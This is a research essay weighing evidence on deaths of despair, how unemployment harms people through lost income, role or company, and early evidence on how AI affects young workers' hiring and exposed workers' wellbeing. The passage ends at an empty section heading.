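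The timing of deaths among black and Hispanic Americans also fits the supply explanation. Deaths from fentanyl, an opioid up to 50 times as strong as heroin, began to surge around 2013. By Case and Deaton's figures, drug deaths among black and Hispanic people without a degree more than doubled between then and 2019. Their social ties are unlikely to have collapsed that quickly. But suicide in both groups also rose by a third, which fentanyl doesn't obviously explain.

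These studies are much stronger evidence against economic decline as a cause of these deaths than against weak ties. Ruhm measured how local economies changed after 1999, so a county whose mines had closed and whose young people had left in the 1980s might show no further decline. If its residents were unusually vulnerable to opioids, his method could miss that vulnerability.

Ruhm later tested despair more directly in *"Despair" and Death in the United States* (2024), measuring it by the number of days in the past month on which people said their mental health was poor. According to the Institute for Family Studies' *Are "Deaths of Despair" Really Caused by Despair?*, he estimates that worsening mental health explains 16 to 29 per cent of the rise in mortality among working-age white Americans, but only 9 to 15 per cent among those who had never attended college. Worse mental health also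 had a smaller effect on suicide than on drug or alcohol deaths. This weak link with suicide is surprising enough to suggest that the survey question may be a poor measure of despair. Case and Deaton regard the suicide rate as the best measure, but using it would make the theory partly circular, because suicide is one of the deaths the theory is supposed to explain.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. In 2017 Case and Deaton wrote that opioid prescribing "added fuel to the flames" but was not the fundamental cause. By 2022 they said they largely agreed with the supply explanation of overdose deaths. They now argue that pain and despair created a baseline demand for opioids, and that drug companies and their political allies turned it into an epidemic.

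Researchers still disagree about whether Americans' pain increased. Cutler and Glaeser found no rise between 2000 and 2016. Case and Deaton reply that pain did rise in the larger survey from which Cutler and Glaeser's sample was drawn. They suspect that too many people dropped out of the smaller survey. If pain didn't rise, a growing need for relief is less likely to have started the epidemic.

### Can weak ties and drug supply multiply each other?

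Drugs and weak social ties may each make the other more deadly. A lonely man in a town without opioids may drink too much and still live to 70. A man with a close family may take OxyContin after an operation and stop when his wife notices a change in him. A lonely man with a large supply of pills may be in more danger than either, because he can keep taking them without anyone noticing.

The table shows invented figures for yearly overdose deaths in a county of 100,000 people. Weak ties double the number of deaths, and plentiful opioids quadruple it.

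| | Few opioids | Plentiful opioids |
|---|---|---|
| Strong ties | 5 | 20 |
| Weak ties | 10 | 40 |

Suppose the county goes from strong ties and few opioids to weak ties and plentiful opioids, and deaths rise from 5 to 40. Removing the opioids would prevent 30 of the 35 extra deaths (86 per cent), and restoring the ties would prevent 20 (57 per cent). The percentages add up to more than 100 because many of the deaths needed both causes. Drugs and broken ties would therefore each be responsible for most of the increase.

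If the effects of the two causes simply added together, the last figure in the table would be 25. To test whether the causes multiply each other's effects, researchers could check if the same increase in drug supply kills more people where social ties are weak.

The evidence is only suggestive. The finding that robots raised overdoses less in counties with more social capital fits the idea, but social capital is a loose measure. Giles and colleagues found no clear effect of Sunday-law repeal on drug poisonings, but the last repeal was in 1991, when opioids were much scarcer, and they suggest that people who left church later may have faced more danger. They also found that states with more deaths of despair in 1995 tended to have more in 2015, with a correlation of 0.62 after allowing for some economic differences. Some places may have been vulnerable before the epidemic, but any lasting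 difference between states could produce that correlation.

A better test would combine the evidence on churches with the evidence on prescription rules. If a larger drug supply is deadlier for people with few social ties, the gap in overdose deaths between states with and without triplicate prescription forms should be widest among people who had few ties before 1996. Researchers would need to measure those ties directly, because a county's church attendance also reflects its residents' age, wealth and politics.

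### What does the fall in overdoses show?

Case and Deaton wrote in 2022 that they saw no reason to expect deaths of despair to decline after the pandemic. Overdose deaths began to fall the next year. Dasgupta reports that they fell 40 per cent, from 112,418 in the twelve months to August 2023 to an estimated 66,937 in the twelve months to April 2026. The overdose death rate is now 19.5 per 100,000, still about three times that of 1999.

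US overdose deaths fell from 81,313 in 2024 to 69,973 in 2025, according to CDC's *U.S. Overdose Deaths Decrease for Third Consecutive Year in 2025* (2026). Deaths involving opioids fell by 10,732, nearly as much as overdose deaths overall. Jennings's *U.S. drug overdose deaths falling, CDC estimates, but some areas still struggling* (2026) lists the agency's possible reasons: wider access to naloxone, a drug that reverses opioid overdoses; more addiction treatment; and changes in the drugs on sale. The agency has not estimated how much each contributed. Experts cited in OPB's *U.S. street drug deaths keep dropping* (2026) also point to weaker fentanyl and fewer young drug users.

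None of these explanations requires communities to have recovered. Marriage, churches and unions did not regain in three years what they had lost over several decades, so overdoses can fall a long way without such a revival. This is strong evidence against the view that only rebuilding communities can stop the deaths, but much weaker evidence that broken communities had no part in causing them. In the invented county, removing the opioids cuts deaths from 40 to 10 even though weak ties still double the risk.

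The pandemic makes the fall in overdose deaths harder to interpret. Dasgupta cites an estimate that the pandemic and its restrictions could account for up to 49 per cent of the increase in these deaths in 2020. The restrictions cut people off from friends and relatives, so some of the later fall may reflect the return of ordinary contact. But they also disrupted work and medical care. Homicides are on course to fall 46 per cent from their 2022 peak, which naloxone can't explain, so a broader recovery may have contributed to both declines.

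Overdose deaths may also have fallen partly because fewer of the heaviest users are still alive. About a quarter of a million people have died of overdoses since the 2023 peak, and many of them were probably in this group. Their loss could reduce later deaths even if the drugs were as dangerous as before and people were just as lonely.

Overdose deaths have not fallen everywhere. Jennings found that they fell in 842 counties in the year to March 2026 but rose in 430, although nearly half of all counties had too few deaths to show a trend. The CDC reports that deaths rose by at least 10 per cent in New Mexico, Arizona and Colorado during 2025. Arizona switched from counterfeit pills to powdered fentanyl later than other states, which may help explain its rise. If researchers knew how social ties had changed in these counties, they could check whether deaths fell more slowly where people were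 more isolated.

Suicide rates are a better guide than overdose deaths to whether despair has eased, because naloxone and weaker fentanyl can reduce overdose deaths but prevent few suicides. Among white Americans without a degree, the suicide rate rose from 17.6 per 100,000 in 1992 to 31.1 in 2019, while it hardly rose among graduates. Opioid supply can't easily explain that gap, although addiction probably contributed to it. Case and Deaton's account is strongest on suicide, but people without degrees lost good jobs as well as marriages and congregations, and national suicide rates don't show which loss did the most harm.

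## Does losing work hurt through lost income, lost role or lost company?

Studies of individual workers can separate the effects of losing income, role and companionship better than regional death rates can, because some events and experiments change one of the three while leaving the others mostly unchanged.

The classic study of job loss is a detailed account of Marienthal, an Austrian village that depended on a single factory, published in 1933 by the Viennese researchers Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel. Most residents lost their work when the factory closed during the Great Depression. They became apathetic rather than rebellious. They had far more free time than before but did less with it, and borrowed only about half as many books from the village library.

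*The Psychosocial Value of Employment* (Hussam, Kelley and colleagues, 2022) quotes an unemployed woman who told researchers studying her village that the day she got back to the factory would be the happiest of her life, and not only because of the money: "stuck here alone between one's own four walls, one isn't really alive". She seems to have missed company, but also having somewhere to go and something to do. Most of her old workmates still lived nearby and also had their days free. The villagers had lost their wages, their work and their daily reason to meet all at once, so that study can't show which loss mattered most.

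Jahoda later listed five things that a job supplies besides pay. It structures the day, keeps people active, links them to goals beyond their own, gives them status and an identity, and brings them into contact with people outside the family. Only contact is clearly a social tie. Status, activity and a timetable belong to the role, and shared purpose is partly role and partly company. A job can provide a role with little company, as it does for a night watchman who works alone, and people can also find company and shared purpose outside work, such as in a choir. Even if Jahoda was right about all five, unemployment could do most of its harm without isolating anyone.

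### How large is the harm?

In *Unemployment impairs mental health* (2009), the psychologists Karsten Paul and Klaus Moser pooled 237 studies that compared people at one point in time and 87 that followed them over time. About 34 per cent of unemployed people had psychological problems, compared with 16 per cent of employed people. Distressed people are more likely to lose their jobs, but the follow-up studies suggest that unemployment also causes distress. The gap between unemployed and employed people was wider in countries with weak unemployment protection, which is some evidence that lost income is part of the harm.

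Life satisfaction falls too. *Unemployment's Life-Satisfaction Cost and Loneliness* (Friehe and Pfeifer, 2025) draws on 22,884 survey responses from Germans of working age in 2013 and 2017. On a scale from 0 to 10, unemployed people averaged 6.2 and employed people 7.4. Adjusting for differences in health, education, household income, personality and many other factors reduced the gap to 0.64 points, about half its original size.

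In *Job Displacement and Mortality* (2009), the economists Daniel Sullivan and Till von Wachter used work and death records to track men in Pennsylvania who had lost long-held jobs in the 1970s and 1980s. In the year after the job loss, the men's death rate was 50 to 100 per cent higher than expected. Twenty years later it was still 10 to 15 per cent higher.

Men whose earnings fell further also had larger increases in mortality, which points to lost income as a cause. But a machinist who takes a large pay cut has often left his trade too, and may have lost his standing with it. The records don't measure friendship or standing, so they can't separate the effects of lost income, role and company.

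### How much passes through money and loneliness?

Friehe and Pfeifer measured loneliness on a scale from 3 to 15 by adding up answers on how often people missed the company of others, felt left out and felt isolated. Unemployed people scored 0.79 points higher than similar employed people, and each point of loneliness went with 0.161 points less life satisfaction. Using the formula for the share that runs through ties, multiplying these two figures gives 0.13 points, or 20 per cent of the 0.64-point loss in life satisfaction.

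The share was about 30 per cent among people whose employer had laid them off since the start of the previous year. It rose to 35 per cent, the highest figure reported for that group, when the researchers entered the three loneliness questions separately. These estimates are probably too low, because people's answers are imprecise. The loneliness score has a reliability of 0.77, and a simple correction for that would raise 20 per cent to about 26 and 30 per cent to about 39. These figures support the weak claim that loneliness is an important part of the harm, but they put it at less than half.

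Other problems may make the estimates too high. The survey measured loneliness and life satisfaction at the same time, so unhappiness may have caused some of the loneliness. The questions also don't separate the loss of company from the loss of a role. A man who still meets his friends every Friday may feel left out when they talk about work and he has nothing to add. Friehe and Pfeifer compared people with the same number of close friends and found that leaving friends and group activities out of the analysis made no noteworthy difference. Most of the 20 per cent therefore seems to concern how people felt about their relationships and their place among others, rather than how many friends they had.

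Loneliness accounted for 25 per cent of the loss among graduates and 18 per cent among non-graduates. Friehe and Pfeifer suggest that people whose identity depends on their job may avoid others after losing it. If so, losing the role causes the loneliness, and a new role might help them more than a lunch club would.

On the role of money, Friehe and Pfeifer cite a 2020 analysis by Luo that used the same German survey. Luo found a gap of 0.62 points between employed and unemployed people. Controlling for household income reduced it to 0.56, and also controlling for satisfaction with finances reduced it to 0.38. Income alone therefore explained less than a tenth of the gap, while income and financial satisfaction together explained nearly two-fifths. The larger figure may exaggerate the effect of money, since people unhappy about being unemployed may be less satisfied with everything, including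 their finances.

Adding these shares to the 20 per cent for loneliness could count the same unhappiness twice. For example, someone who stops going to the pub because he can't afford a round may be both worried about money and lonely.

### Do unemployed people lose company?

Losing a job takes away workmates, but friendships outside work seem fairly durable. Friehe and Pfeifer review a Swiss study in which people's networks did not shrink on average after job loss, but people received less practical and emotional support. In other research, unemployed people took part less in public social life but more in private gatherings. In another study, people's number of friends did not change, but they felt less a part of society.

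*Social Contacts, Unemployment, and Experienced Well-Being* (Hoang and Knabe, 2022) uses time diaries from a British survey in 2014–15, in which people recorded what they did, whom they were with and how much they enjoyed it. Unemployed people spent over two more waking hours alone than employed people. They also enjoyed the same activities less, partly because they were more often alone.

But this extra solitude did not make their days less enjoyable overall, because people generally enjoyed colleagues' company only a little. People with a partner enjoyed work no more with others present than alone. Single people did enjoy company at work, but those who were unemployed partly made up for its loss by spending more time with others outside work. Hoang and Knabe found that lost contact did not contribute significantly to the difference in daily enjoyment between employed and unemployed people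 in either group. But only 124 people in their sample were unemployed, so they could have missed a moderate effect. The diaries also couldn't show whether someone missed a particular colleague.

Unemployed people in the diary survey enjoyed their days about as much as employed people, partly because they avoided work, which many people dislike. Yet they were much less satisfied with their lives. According to an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, most unemployed people can enjoy their days but suffer when they reflect on their lives. If missing company were the main problem, one would expect them to enjoy their days less.

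Studies disagree on whether social ties reduce the harm of unemployment. Friehe and Pfeifer describe a 2009 study in which Winkelmann found, contrary to expectation, that people who visited friends, played sport or went to church lost no less life satisfaction than others when they became unemployed. Kuhn and Brulé (2019) found that having at least one person who gave strong emotional support reduced the harm, and that regular religious attendance reduced it most. Having many friends didn't help and could make things worse.

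Unemployment also seems to hurt less where it is common. Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb (2011), in *Changing Identity*, review studies from Britain, Germany, Australia and South Africa in which the gap in wellbeing between employed and unemployed people narrowed as local unemployment rose. In Switzerland the gap was smaller where fewer voters supported cutting unemployment benefits, and the researchers took this low support as a sign of a weaker work ethic. Economists usually explain these results by social norms, arguing that being out of work is less shameful when the neighbours are too.

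Company could partly explain why unemployment tends to hurt less where more people are out of work, because an unemployed person there has more people to meet during the working day. This pattern also counts against the idea that losses always hurt more when many people suffer them together. But shared unemployment does not reliably protect people, since the people of Marienthal became apathetic even though nearly everyone around them was out of work.

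### Retiring from unemployment

A long-term unemployed person who retires can gain the social standing of a pensioner without gaining a job or new workmates. Hetschko and colleagues used this change to study the effect of social standing. They followed Germans aged 50 or over between 1984 and 2009, comparing 696 people who retired from long-term unemployment with about 2,100 who retired from work. All of them said they did not intend to return to work.

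Life satisfaction stayed at about 7.2 out of 10 among people who retired from work, but rose from 6.12 to 6.47 among the long-term unemployed when they retired. Their household income, adjusted for household size, rose by only about 6 per cent, from €1,208 to €1,283. After the researchers allowed for changes in income, health and family circumstances, men who retired from unemployment and had no earlier long spell of it gained 0.41 points more than men who retired from work. Comparable women showed no clear gain, though women who had also been unemployed earlier did gain when they retired.

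Hetschko and colleagues attribute the rise to social expectations. Society expects a man of 59 to work but not a pensioner of 61, so the same day without work no longer counts as a failure. They conclude that the norm to work is solely responsible for the lasting harm of unemployment, and that missing routine or contact matters little in the long run. In an article for VoxEU, an economics website, they write more cautiously that lost identity seems to be the major part of the long-term psychological harm.

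Even the cautious version may be too strong. The researchers assumed that retiring left the daily lives of the unemployed unchanged, and did not measure how often they saw other people. Many of the retirees' friends were probably retiring at around the same age, which would have given them more daytime company. A pension is also more secure than a means-tested benefit of the same size, and a pensioner no longer has to apply for jobs or satisfy the employment office. People who had been looking for work before they retired gained about 0.43 points more than those who had not, although this estimate is uncertain.

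Hetschko and colleagues also had records of a smaller group, 258 people who were working three years before retirement and then became unemployed. Their average life satisfaction was 6.31 in their last year of work, 6.25 while unemployed and 6.61 after retiring, so the rise at retirement was six times the earlier fall. Some of them may already have been worried about their jobs in that last year, which would make the measured fall too small. But some of the gain may also come from benefits of retirement unrelated to what they lost when they became unemployed.

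The study tests whether restoring the standing that came with a role helps people, without restoring its duties or timetable. It supports the view that standing matters, at least for men. It can't show how much company matters, because company may have changed at the same time.

### Paid work or plain cash in a refugee camp

Hussam and colleagues ran an experiment that compared a job with the same money and no job. They worked in camps in Bangladesh that house Rohingya refugees from Myanmar, who may not legally take formal jobs there. The 745 participants were aged 18 to 45, about 30 per cent were women, and only 11 per cent had worked in the previous month. The researchers assigned small areas of the camps at random to one of three groups for eight weeks:

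- People in the work group recorded what fifteen neighbours were doing, four times a day, on about three days a week. This took around two and a half hours a day and earned them an average of 450 taka a week, about $5.30.
- People in the cash group received 450 taka a week for answering a five-minute weekly survey.
- People in the control group received 50 taka a week for answering the same survey.

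The payment was large for the setting. The researchers estimate that it at least doubled what a refugee could consume in a week.

Work raised an index of psychological and social wellbeing by 0.21 units compared with the control group, while cash raised it by 0.06, which could easily be chance. The index combines seven measures, including depression, stress, life satisfaction, self-worth and sociability. Life satisfaction rose clearly in both groups, but work improved the other six measures more than cash did. Depression fell by 0.24 standard deviations in the work group. For comparison, participants who had lost a friend or relative in the violence in Myanmar began the study with depression scores 0.26 standard deviations worse than the others.

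The workers also seemed to value the work for itself. At the end, the researchers unexpectedly offered them one more week. About 70 per cent were willing to do it for nothing, and 55 per cent turned down about $2.50 for answering a short survey so that they could work unpaid. Half the participants had received a certificate to show future employers, but having one made no difference to the workers' wellbeing. A few may still have hoped that the unpaid week would lead to a paid job.

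The gain did not come mainly from company. The job required people to leave their tents but not to talk to anyone. Workers had only about half a conversation a day more than the cash group, and the average refugee already spoke to 14 adults a day. The extra conversations also happened on days they were not working. Boredom did not explain the result either, since people who had been idle for longer each day did not gain more.

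Self-worth within the family changed more. The researchers asked participants to rank themselves against the person who brought the greatest value to their family. Men ranked themselves higher when they had work but lower when they received only cash, while women ranked themselves higher in both groups. Men are the traditional breadwinners in this community, and some may have seen the cash as a handout, even though the researchers presented it as payment for the surveys.

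The comparison between work and cash tests the effect of restoring a role while income and company stay almost the same. It is strong evidence that a role can improve wellbeing without new friendships, but it doesn't show that company is unimportant, because the job hardly changed how much company people had. People in the crowded camp already spent nearly four hours a day socialising, so work was probably scarcer than company.

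Comparing refugees who received cash with those who did not is a looser version of the compensation test. It shows how extra money affects people without work, but most of these refugees had not recently lost a wage that the cash could replace.

### A guaranteed job in Marienthal

Almost ninety years after the factory study, the Austrian employment service offered a job to every long-term unemployed resident of Gramatneusiedl, the municipality that includes Marienthal. Kasy and Lehner, who describe the programme in *Employing the unemployed of Marienthal* (2025), helped design it as an experiment. They matched 62 people into pairs by age, sex, health, past unemployment and other traits, and chose at random which person in each pair would start first. The early group began training in October 2020 and work in December. The others were due to start work in April 2021, so a survey in February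 2021 could compare people with jobs to similar people still waiting.

Most jobs were in a new social enterprise, where people did carpentry, gardening, childcare and similar work. Average monthly income rose by €392, from €888 to €1,280. The table shows other effects, on scales where 0 is the worst possible answer and 1 the best. The last column gives the probability of a gain at least that large if the programme had no effect.

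| Outcome | Waiting | In the early group | Difference | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall wellbeing | 0.58 | 0.73 | +0.15 | 3% |
| Freedom from financial strain | 0.44 | 0.64 | +0.20 | Under 1% |
| Social recognition | 0.62 | 0.75 | +0.14 | 3% |
| Activity | 0.56 | 0.67 | +0.11 | 6% |
| Social interaction | 0.57 | 0.65 | +0.09 | 12% |
| Shared purpose | 0.55 | 0.62 | +0.06 | 16% |
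| Structured time | 0.67 | 0.72 | +0.05 | 17% |
| Number of contacts | 0.52 | 0.55 | +0.03 | 46% |

Money and recognition improved most. The results on company are less clear. One measure of contact, part of a scale of social inclusion, rose sharply from 0.43 to 0.94, but people's number of contacts and the strength of their networks barely changed. About 40 people answered most of these questions, and only 24 answered those on networks. The pandemic was also under way, so any result on contact is hard to generalise. Depression and anxiety improved slightly, but those differences could easily be due to chance.

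Kasy and Lehner also surveyed long-term unemployed people in three similar towns that had no programme. People in Gramatneusiedl who were still waiting for a job rated their social status 0.12 higher on the same scale than people in those towns did, and as high as people who had already started work. The promise of a job may have restored their standing before they had any workmates, though they had just begun training and could have met people there. Most of the benefits appeared only once work began. A year later, participants still reported higher status and wellbeing than people in the other towns, but no more contacts. Only about a third of the people approached in those towns answered, so the respondents may have been unusual.

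The programme is a restoration test, but it restored income, role and company together. A group given €392 a month, the amount participants gained in income, without a job would have helped to separate the three effects, as the cash group did in Bangladesh. The comparison would also have been fair on cost, because the programme cost the government an extra €388 per person per month up to the end of 2022.

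### Money without a job

OpenResearch, an American research organisation, ran one of the largest trials of money alone. It gave 1,000 people on low incomes $1,000 a month for three years, while 2,000 others received $50 a month. *Does Income Affect Health?* (Miller, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) reports that the money reduced stress and mental distress in the first year, but these gains had disappeared by the second. The researchers found no improvement in physical health.

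This is a weak version of the compensation test because the trial recruited people with low incomes, not people who had lost jobs, and many were working when it began. Someone with a job may use $1,000 a month to pay off a credit card, while someone who has just lost one may need it to keep their flat. Replacing a lost wage could therefore do more good than adding the same amount to a steady income. Still, the trial suggests that the mental health benefits of money can fade even while the payments continue.

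### Comparing the channels

The table shows what differed in each comparison and what stayed roughly the same. Effect sizes can't be compared between rows because the researchers used different scales.

| Comparison | Roughly the same | What changed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployed Germans before and after retiring (Hetschko and colleagues) | Income, lack of a job | Standing, pressure to find work, perhaps company | Life satisfaction up 0.35 points out of 10 |
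| Refugees with work or cash (Hussam and colleagues) | Income, company | Role | Work better by 0.15 units |
| Refugees with or without cash (Hussam and colleagues) | Lack of a job, company | Income | Up 0.06 units, possibly by chance |
| Austrians in guaranteed jobs or waiting (Kasy and Lehner) | Town | Income, role and company | Wellbeing up 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1 |
| Americans with large or small monthly payments (OpenResearch) | Mostly job and company | Income | Less distress in the first year only |

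Lost role has the best experimental support. In the camp, about 70 per cent of the gain from paid work (0.15 of 0.21 units) came on top of the effect of cash. That percentage is rough, because the effect of cash is uncertain and may have been smaller than usual if some men resented the cash. The evidence from German retirees also supports this explanation, but less strongly, because more than their standing may have changed.

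Lost income matters too, though probably less for wellbeing than expected. Estimates for Germany attribute between under a tenth and nearly two-fifths of the fall in life satisfaction to it, depending on whether feelings about money are included. The cash experiments found small or temporary gains in mental health. Income could matter more for survival, because Sullivan and von Wachter found that mortality rose most among men whose earnings fell most. None of the wellbeing experiments was large or long enough to measure deaths.

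Lost company seems to explain less of the harm than lost role does. Loneliness statistically accounts for a fifth to a third of the lost life satisfaction, and some of that probably reflects lost standing. The British diaries show no clear effect on daily enjoyment, and the Austrian jobs improved people's lives without clearly enlarging their networks. Job loss therefore seems unlikely to harm the average person mainly by dissolving social ties. It could still do so for some people, such as a widower whose only regular conversations were at work.

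The evidence against lost company as an explanation is weaker than the evidence for lost role, because nobody in these studies received company without a job. A better experiment would pay four groups of unemployed people the same amount. One group would do useful work alone, the second would do the same work as a team, the third would meet regularly with no work to do, and the fourth would receive only the money. If the people who only met recovered as much as those who worked alone, company would deserve as much attention as role.

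### Would the results carry over?

Hussam and colleagues call their experiment a proof of concept and warn against applying its results too widely. The refugees had fled mass violence, 78 per cent screened as depressed, and they had almost no chance of ordinary work. A small job may have meant more to them than it would to a laid-off accountant with savings and a good chance of another post. But the job was part-time and everyone knew it would end after eight weeks, whereas losing a twenty-year career takes away a much larger role. Company could also matter more elsewhere, since few people who live alone in a city talk to 14 adults a day.

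The Austrian participants were closer to workers in other rich countries, but not typical of people who have just lost a job. On average they were about 45 and had been unemployed for more than four of the previous ten years. Nearly a third had a recorded health condition or disability. Many had probably lost touch with their old colleagues long before, so a new job could restore their role more easily than their former friendships. The programme also fitted the work to each person's interests and health, and nobody lost benefits for refusing a job. Compulsory work chosen without regard to these might do much less for someone's self-respect.

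All these experiments compare having a job with having none. They don't show what happens to people who stay in work but no longer need the skill that gave them their standing, such as a typesetter moved to a warehouse or a translator who now corrects a machine's drafts. If standing matters most, such people could be badly hurt without appearing in the unemployment figures, and a job guarantee that offered them whatever work was available would not restore their standing.

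## What is AI doing to jobs and occupational roles?

By late 2026, AI seems to have taken few jobs from people who already had them, but it may have kept many young people from getting a first job. The most detailed evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, a study of American payrolls that first appeared in 2025. Its latest revision (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from the payroll company ADP to follow between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month.

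Employment at these firms grew by about 6 per cent between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026. It grew by about 4 per cent even in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and rose by about 10 per cent in the other three.

By the study's figures, of every 1,000 workers of that age in November 2022, about 570 had jobs in the more exposed occupations and 430 in the less exposed ones. By June 2026, those numbers would be about 507 and 473. If the more exposed jobs had grown by 10 per cent, as the less exposed ones did, there would be 627 of them. The figure of 507 is 19 per cent below that. In data to July 2025, the shortfall was 15 per cent.

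About 980 of the original 1,000 jobs remain across all occupations, so the 120 missing jobs don't mean that 120 people are out of work. Someone who gives up on programming and becomes a nursing assistant widens the gap twice, by lowering the number of programmers and raising the number of nursing assistants.

The gap opened because employers hired fewer beginners. Young workers who already had jobs became less likely to leave or lose them, and that likelihood fell at least as much in highly exposed occupations as in the least exposed ones. Base pay didn't change much. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite suggestive evidence of more layoffs among exposed graduates in California, but the typical person affected is a 23-year-old who never gets a first job as a software developer, rather than a 45-year-old developer who loses hers.

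### How researchers measure exposure

O\*NET, an American government database, lists the tasks in each occupation. For their study's main measure, Tyna Eloundou and colleagues had GPT-4, an OpenAI model, rate these tasks. A task counts in full if a language model could at least halve the time it takes without lowering quality, and as half if that would require extra software built around the model. A proofreader with two tasks of the first kind, one of the second and one that AI can't speed up would score (1 + 1 + 0.5 + 0) / 4 = 0.625.

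A high score doesn't mean a job will disappear. OpenAI's *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026) gives several reasons an occupation can survive when AI can do much of its work. Customers may want to deal with a person, the law may require someone to be accountable, or lower prices may increase demand. Everyone with the same job title also gets the same score, although their work may differ considerably.

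Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore also used records of what people ask Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to do. These records distinguish automation, where people hand a task over, from complementary use, where they work on it with the model. Young people's employment fell in occupations with more automation, but not in those with more complementary use. Among workers over 40, employment grew slightly faster in occupations with more complementary use. This is the study's best evidence that AI caused the gap, though it relies on one company's users.

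### How much of the gap is due to AI?

Occupations more exposed to AI differ from others in many ways, so the researchers checked whether those other differences could explain the gap in job growth. The table shows the gap between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, in percentage points, after adjusting for different characteristics.

| What the comparison allows for | Ages 22–25 | Ages 41–49 |
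|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | −17.9 | +3.1 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | +2.5 |
| Working from home | −15.2 | +2.1 |
| Share of workers with degrees | −9.1 | 0.0 |
| All three | −8.0 | +0.8 |

Allowing for education halves the gap for young workers, and the margin of error then includes zero. Demand for graduates may have weakened for reasons unrelated to AI. But AI may also be good at the written, formal knowledge that universities teach, in which case allowing for education removes part of AI's effect. The researchers found a similar gap in jobs that don't require a degree, which is some evidence that AI is responsible. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025), since extended to the first half of 2026, also supports this explanation. In occupations whose exposure to AI had grown most, employment of workers under 30 fell by about 9 per cent from early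 2023, and by about 15 per cent among young workers without a degree.

More and less exposed occupations had also diverged during the pandemic, before ChatGPT existed, but had returned to roughly their earlier relative positions by November 2022. The gap is larger in the ADP records than in national surveys. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive and don't claim to have estimated AI's effect.

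Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, did not find the effect in a monthly government survey. Unemployment among recent graduates did not jump in the summer of 2026 compared with earlier summers, nor did it rise significantly relative to older graduates or young people without degrees. The conclusion was the same when they also counted people who said they wanted a job but weren't officially unemployed.

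Both results can be right. A graduate who wanted to be an analyst and now works in a café isn't in an exposed occupation, but she doesn't raise the unemployment rate because she has a job. She has lost the role she trained for but still has an income, though probably a smaller one. The survey also includes far fewer young workers than the payroll records, so it could miss a moderate effect.

Broader figures are similarly inconclusive. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes a report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, which found that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than its pre-pandemic trend implies. That is about 4.5 per cent of white-collar jobs, but only about 1 per cent of all American employment. The report's researchers also think that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may account for some of the shortfall.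 EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that an October analysis by Yale's Budget Lab found no clear link between AI use and employment. The wider economy was still adding jobs, including 165,000 in October, according to PBS News' *What to know about a better-than-expected jobs report amid AI bubble concerns* (2026).

There is less evidence from other countries. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a Danish study that found no discernible effect on overall employment, and a British one in which firms highly exposed to AI slowed their hiring, especially of junior staff. Four months after ChatGPT's release, freelance writers on one online platform were earning 5.2 per cent less a month, and demand for freelance translation also fell sharply. *There Are Now Growing Signs That AI Is Hurting Employment* (Wilkins, 2026) reports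 a Goldman Sachs analysis in which the link between AI exposure and unemployment had spread from technology to finance, telecoms and administration, but only in American data.

People's expectations of AI's effect on jobs are much worse than their experience so far. In March 2026, 70 per cent of Americans expected AI to reduce job opportunities, up from 56 per cent a year earlier, according to Quinnipiac polls cited in TechEquity's *AI & Jobs*. SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026) describes a YouGov survey of 1,250 American workers from that summer, commissioned by the sociologist Jeffrey Dixon. Only about 3 per cent said they had lost a job to AI since 2023, while about 9 per cent credited it with a promotion or other advancement. Three per cent of the sample is fewer than 40 people, and workers may not know why they lost a job. A question about lost jobs also misses people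 who were never hired.

### How are exposed workers doing?

The longest study of exposed workers' welfare, *Artificial intelligence and the wellbeing of workers* (Giuntella, König and Stella, 2025), used a German survey that followed the same people from 2000 to 2020. It compared workers in more and less exposed occupations before and after AI spread through German firms. The two groups had followed similar paths beforehand. The study found no sizeable harm to exposed workers' wellbeing or mental health afterwards, and some sign of better physical health, perhaps because their jobs had become less strenuous.

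This finding is reassuring but not very firm. In a 2023 version of the paper published by IZA, a network of labour economists, the same researchers reported that workers exposed to AI became less satisfied with their jobs and lives, though their mental health did not suffer. The result probably depends on how the researchers set up the comparison, since it changed so much between versions. The data also end two years before ChatGPT, so they mostly concern older and narrower kinds of AI.

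In more recent studies, researchers ask workers whether they use AI. Bather, Cuevas and colleagues (2026), in *Associations of artificial intelligence use at work with psychological distress*, analysed a US Census Bureau survey of 6,238 employed adults from March 2026. Respondents reported which of eleven kinds of task, from coding to customer support, they had used AI for. Those who used it for roughly three more kinds of task had slightly higher life satisfaction, by 0.11 standard deviations. They were also 13 per cent more likely to feel lonely at least sometimes, which would be a rise from about 26 to 30 per cent of workers. AI use had no clear link with serious distress.

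In the survey, heavy AI use was linked to loneliness but not to lower satisfaction. That counts against the idea that AI is already harming workers mainly through their relationships, although the benefits of a better or easier job could hide a real loss of company. The survey also covers a single month, so lonely people may use AI more. The link with loneliness appeared only after the researchers adjusted for income and education, because richer workers use more AI and feel less lonely. Bather and colleagues suggest that people who ask AI for help have fewer casual exchanges with coworkers, but they had no data on those exchanges.

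European results are mixed. *AI and Worker Well-Being* (Bryson, Kauhanen and Rouvinen, 2026) found no link between AI use and job satisfaction among 5,742 Finnish employees in 2023, although people who worked with AI were more enthusiastic about their work. Fear of losing work to technology had not grown since 2018, and it did not predict who later changed occupation or lost a job. But only 9 per cent of the employees used AI themselves, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect. *Equal Provision, Unequal Benefit*, which covers more than 8,000 employees in the EU, found slightly lower life satisfaction and financial security among those more exposed to AI. It counts automated tracking and software that allocates work as exposure, so the cause may be closer supervision rather than AI's ability to do the job.

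All these studies surveyed people who have jobs, but the payroll evidence suggests that AI has mostly affected people trying to get one. None of the studies followed graduates who hoped to enter exposed occupations, and those graduates could be miserable even if the workers surveyed are content.

### Keeping the job but losing the standing

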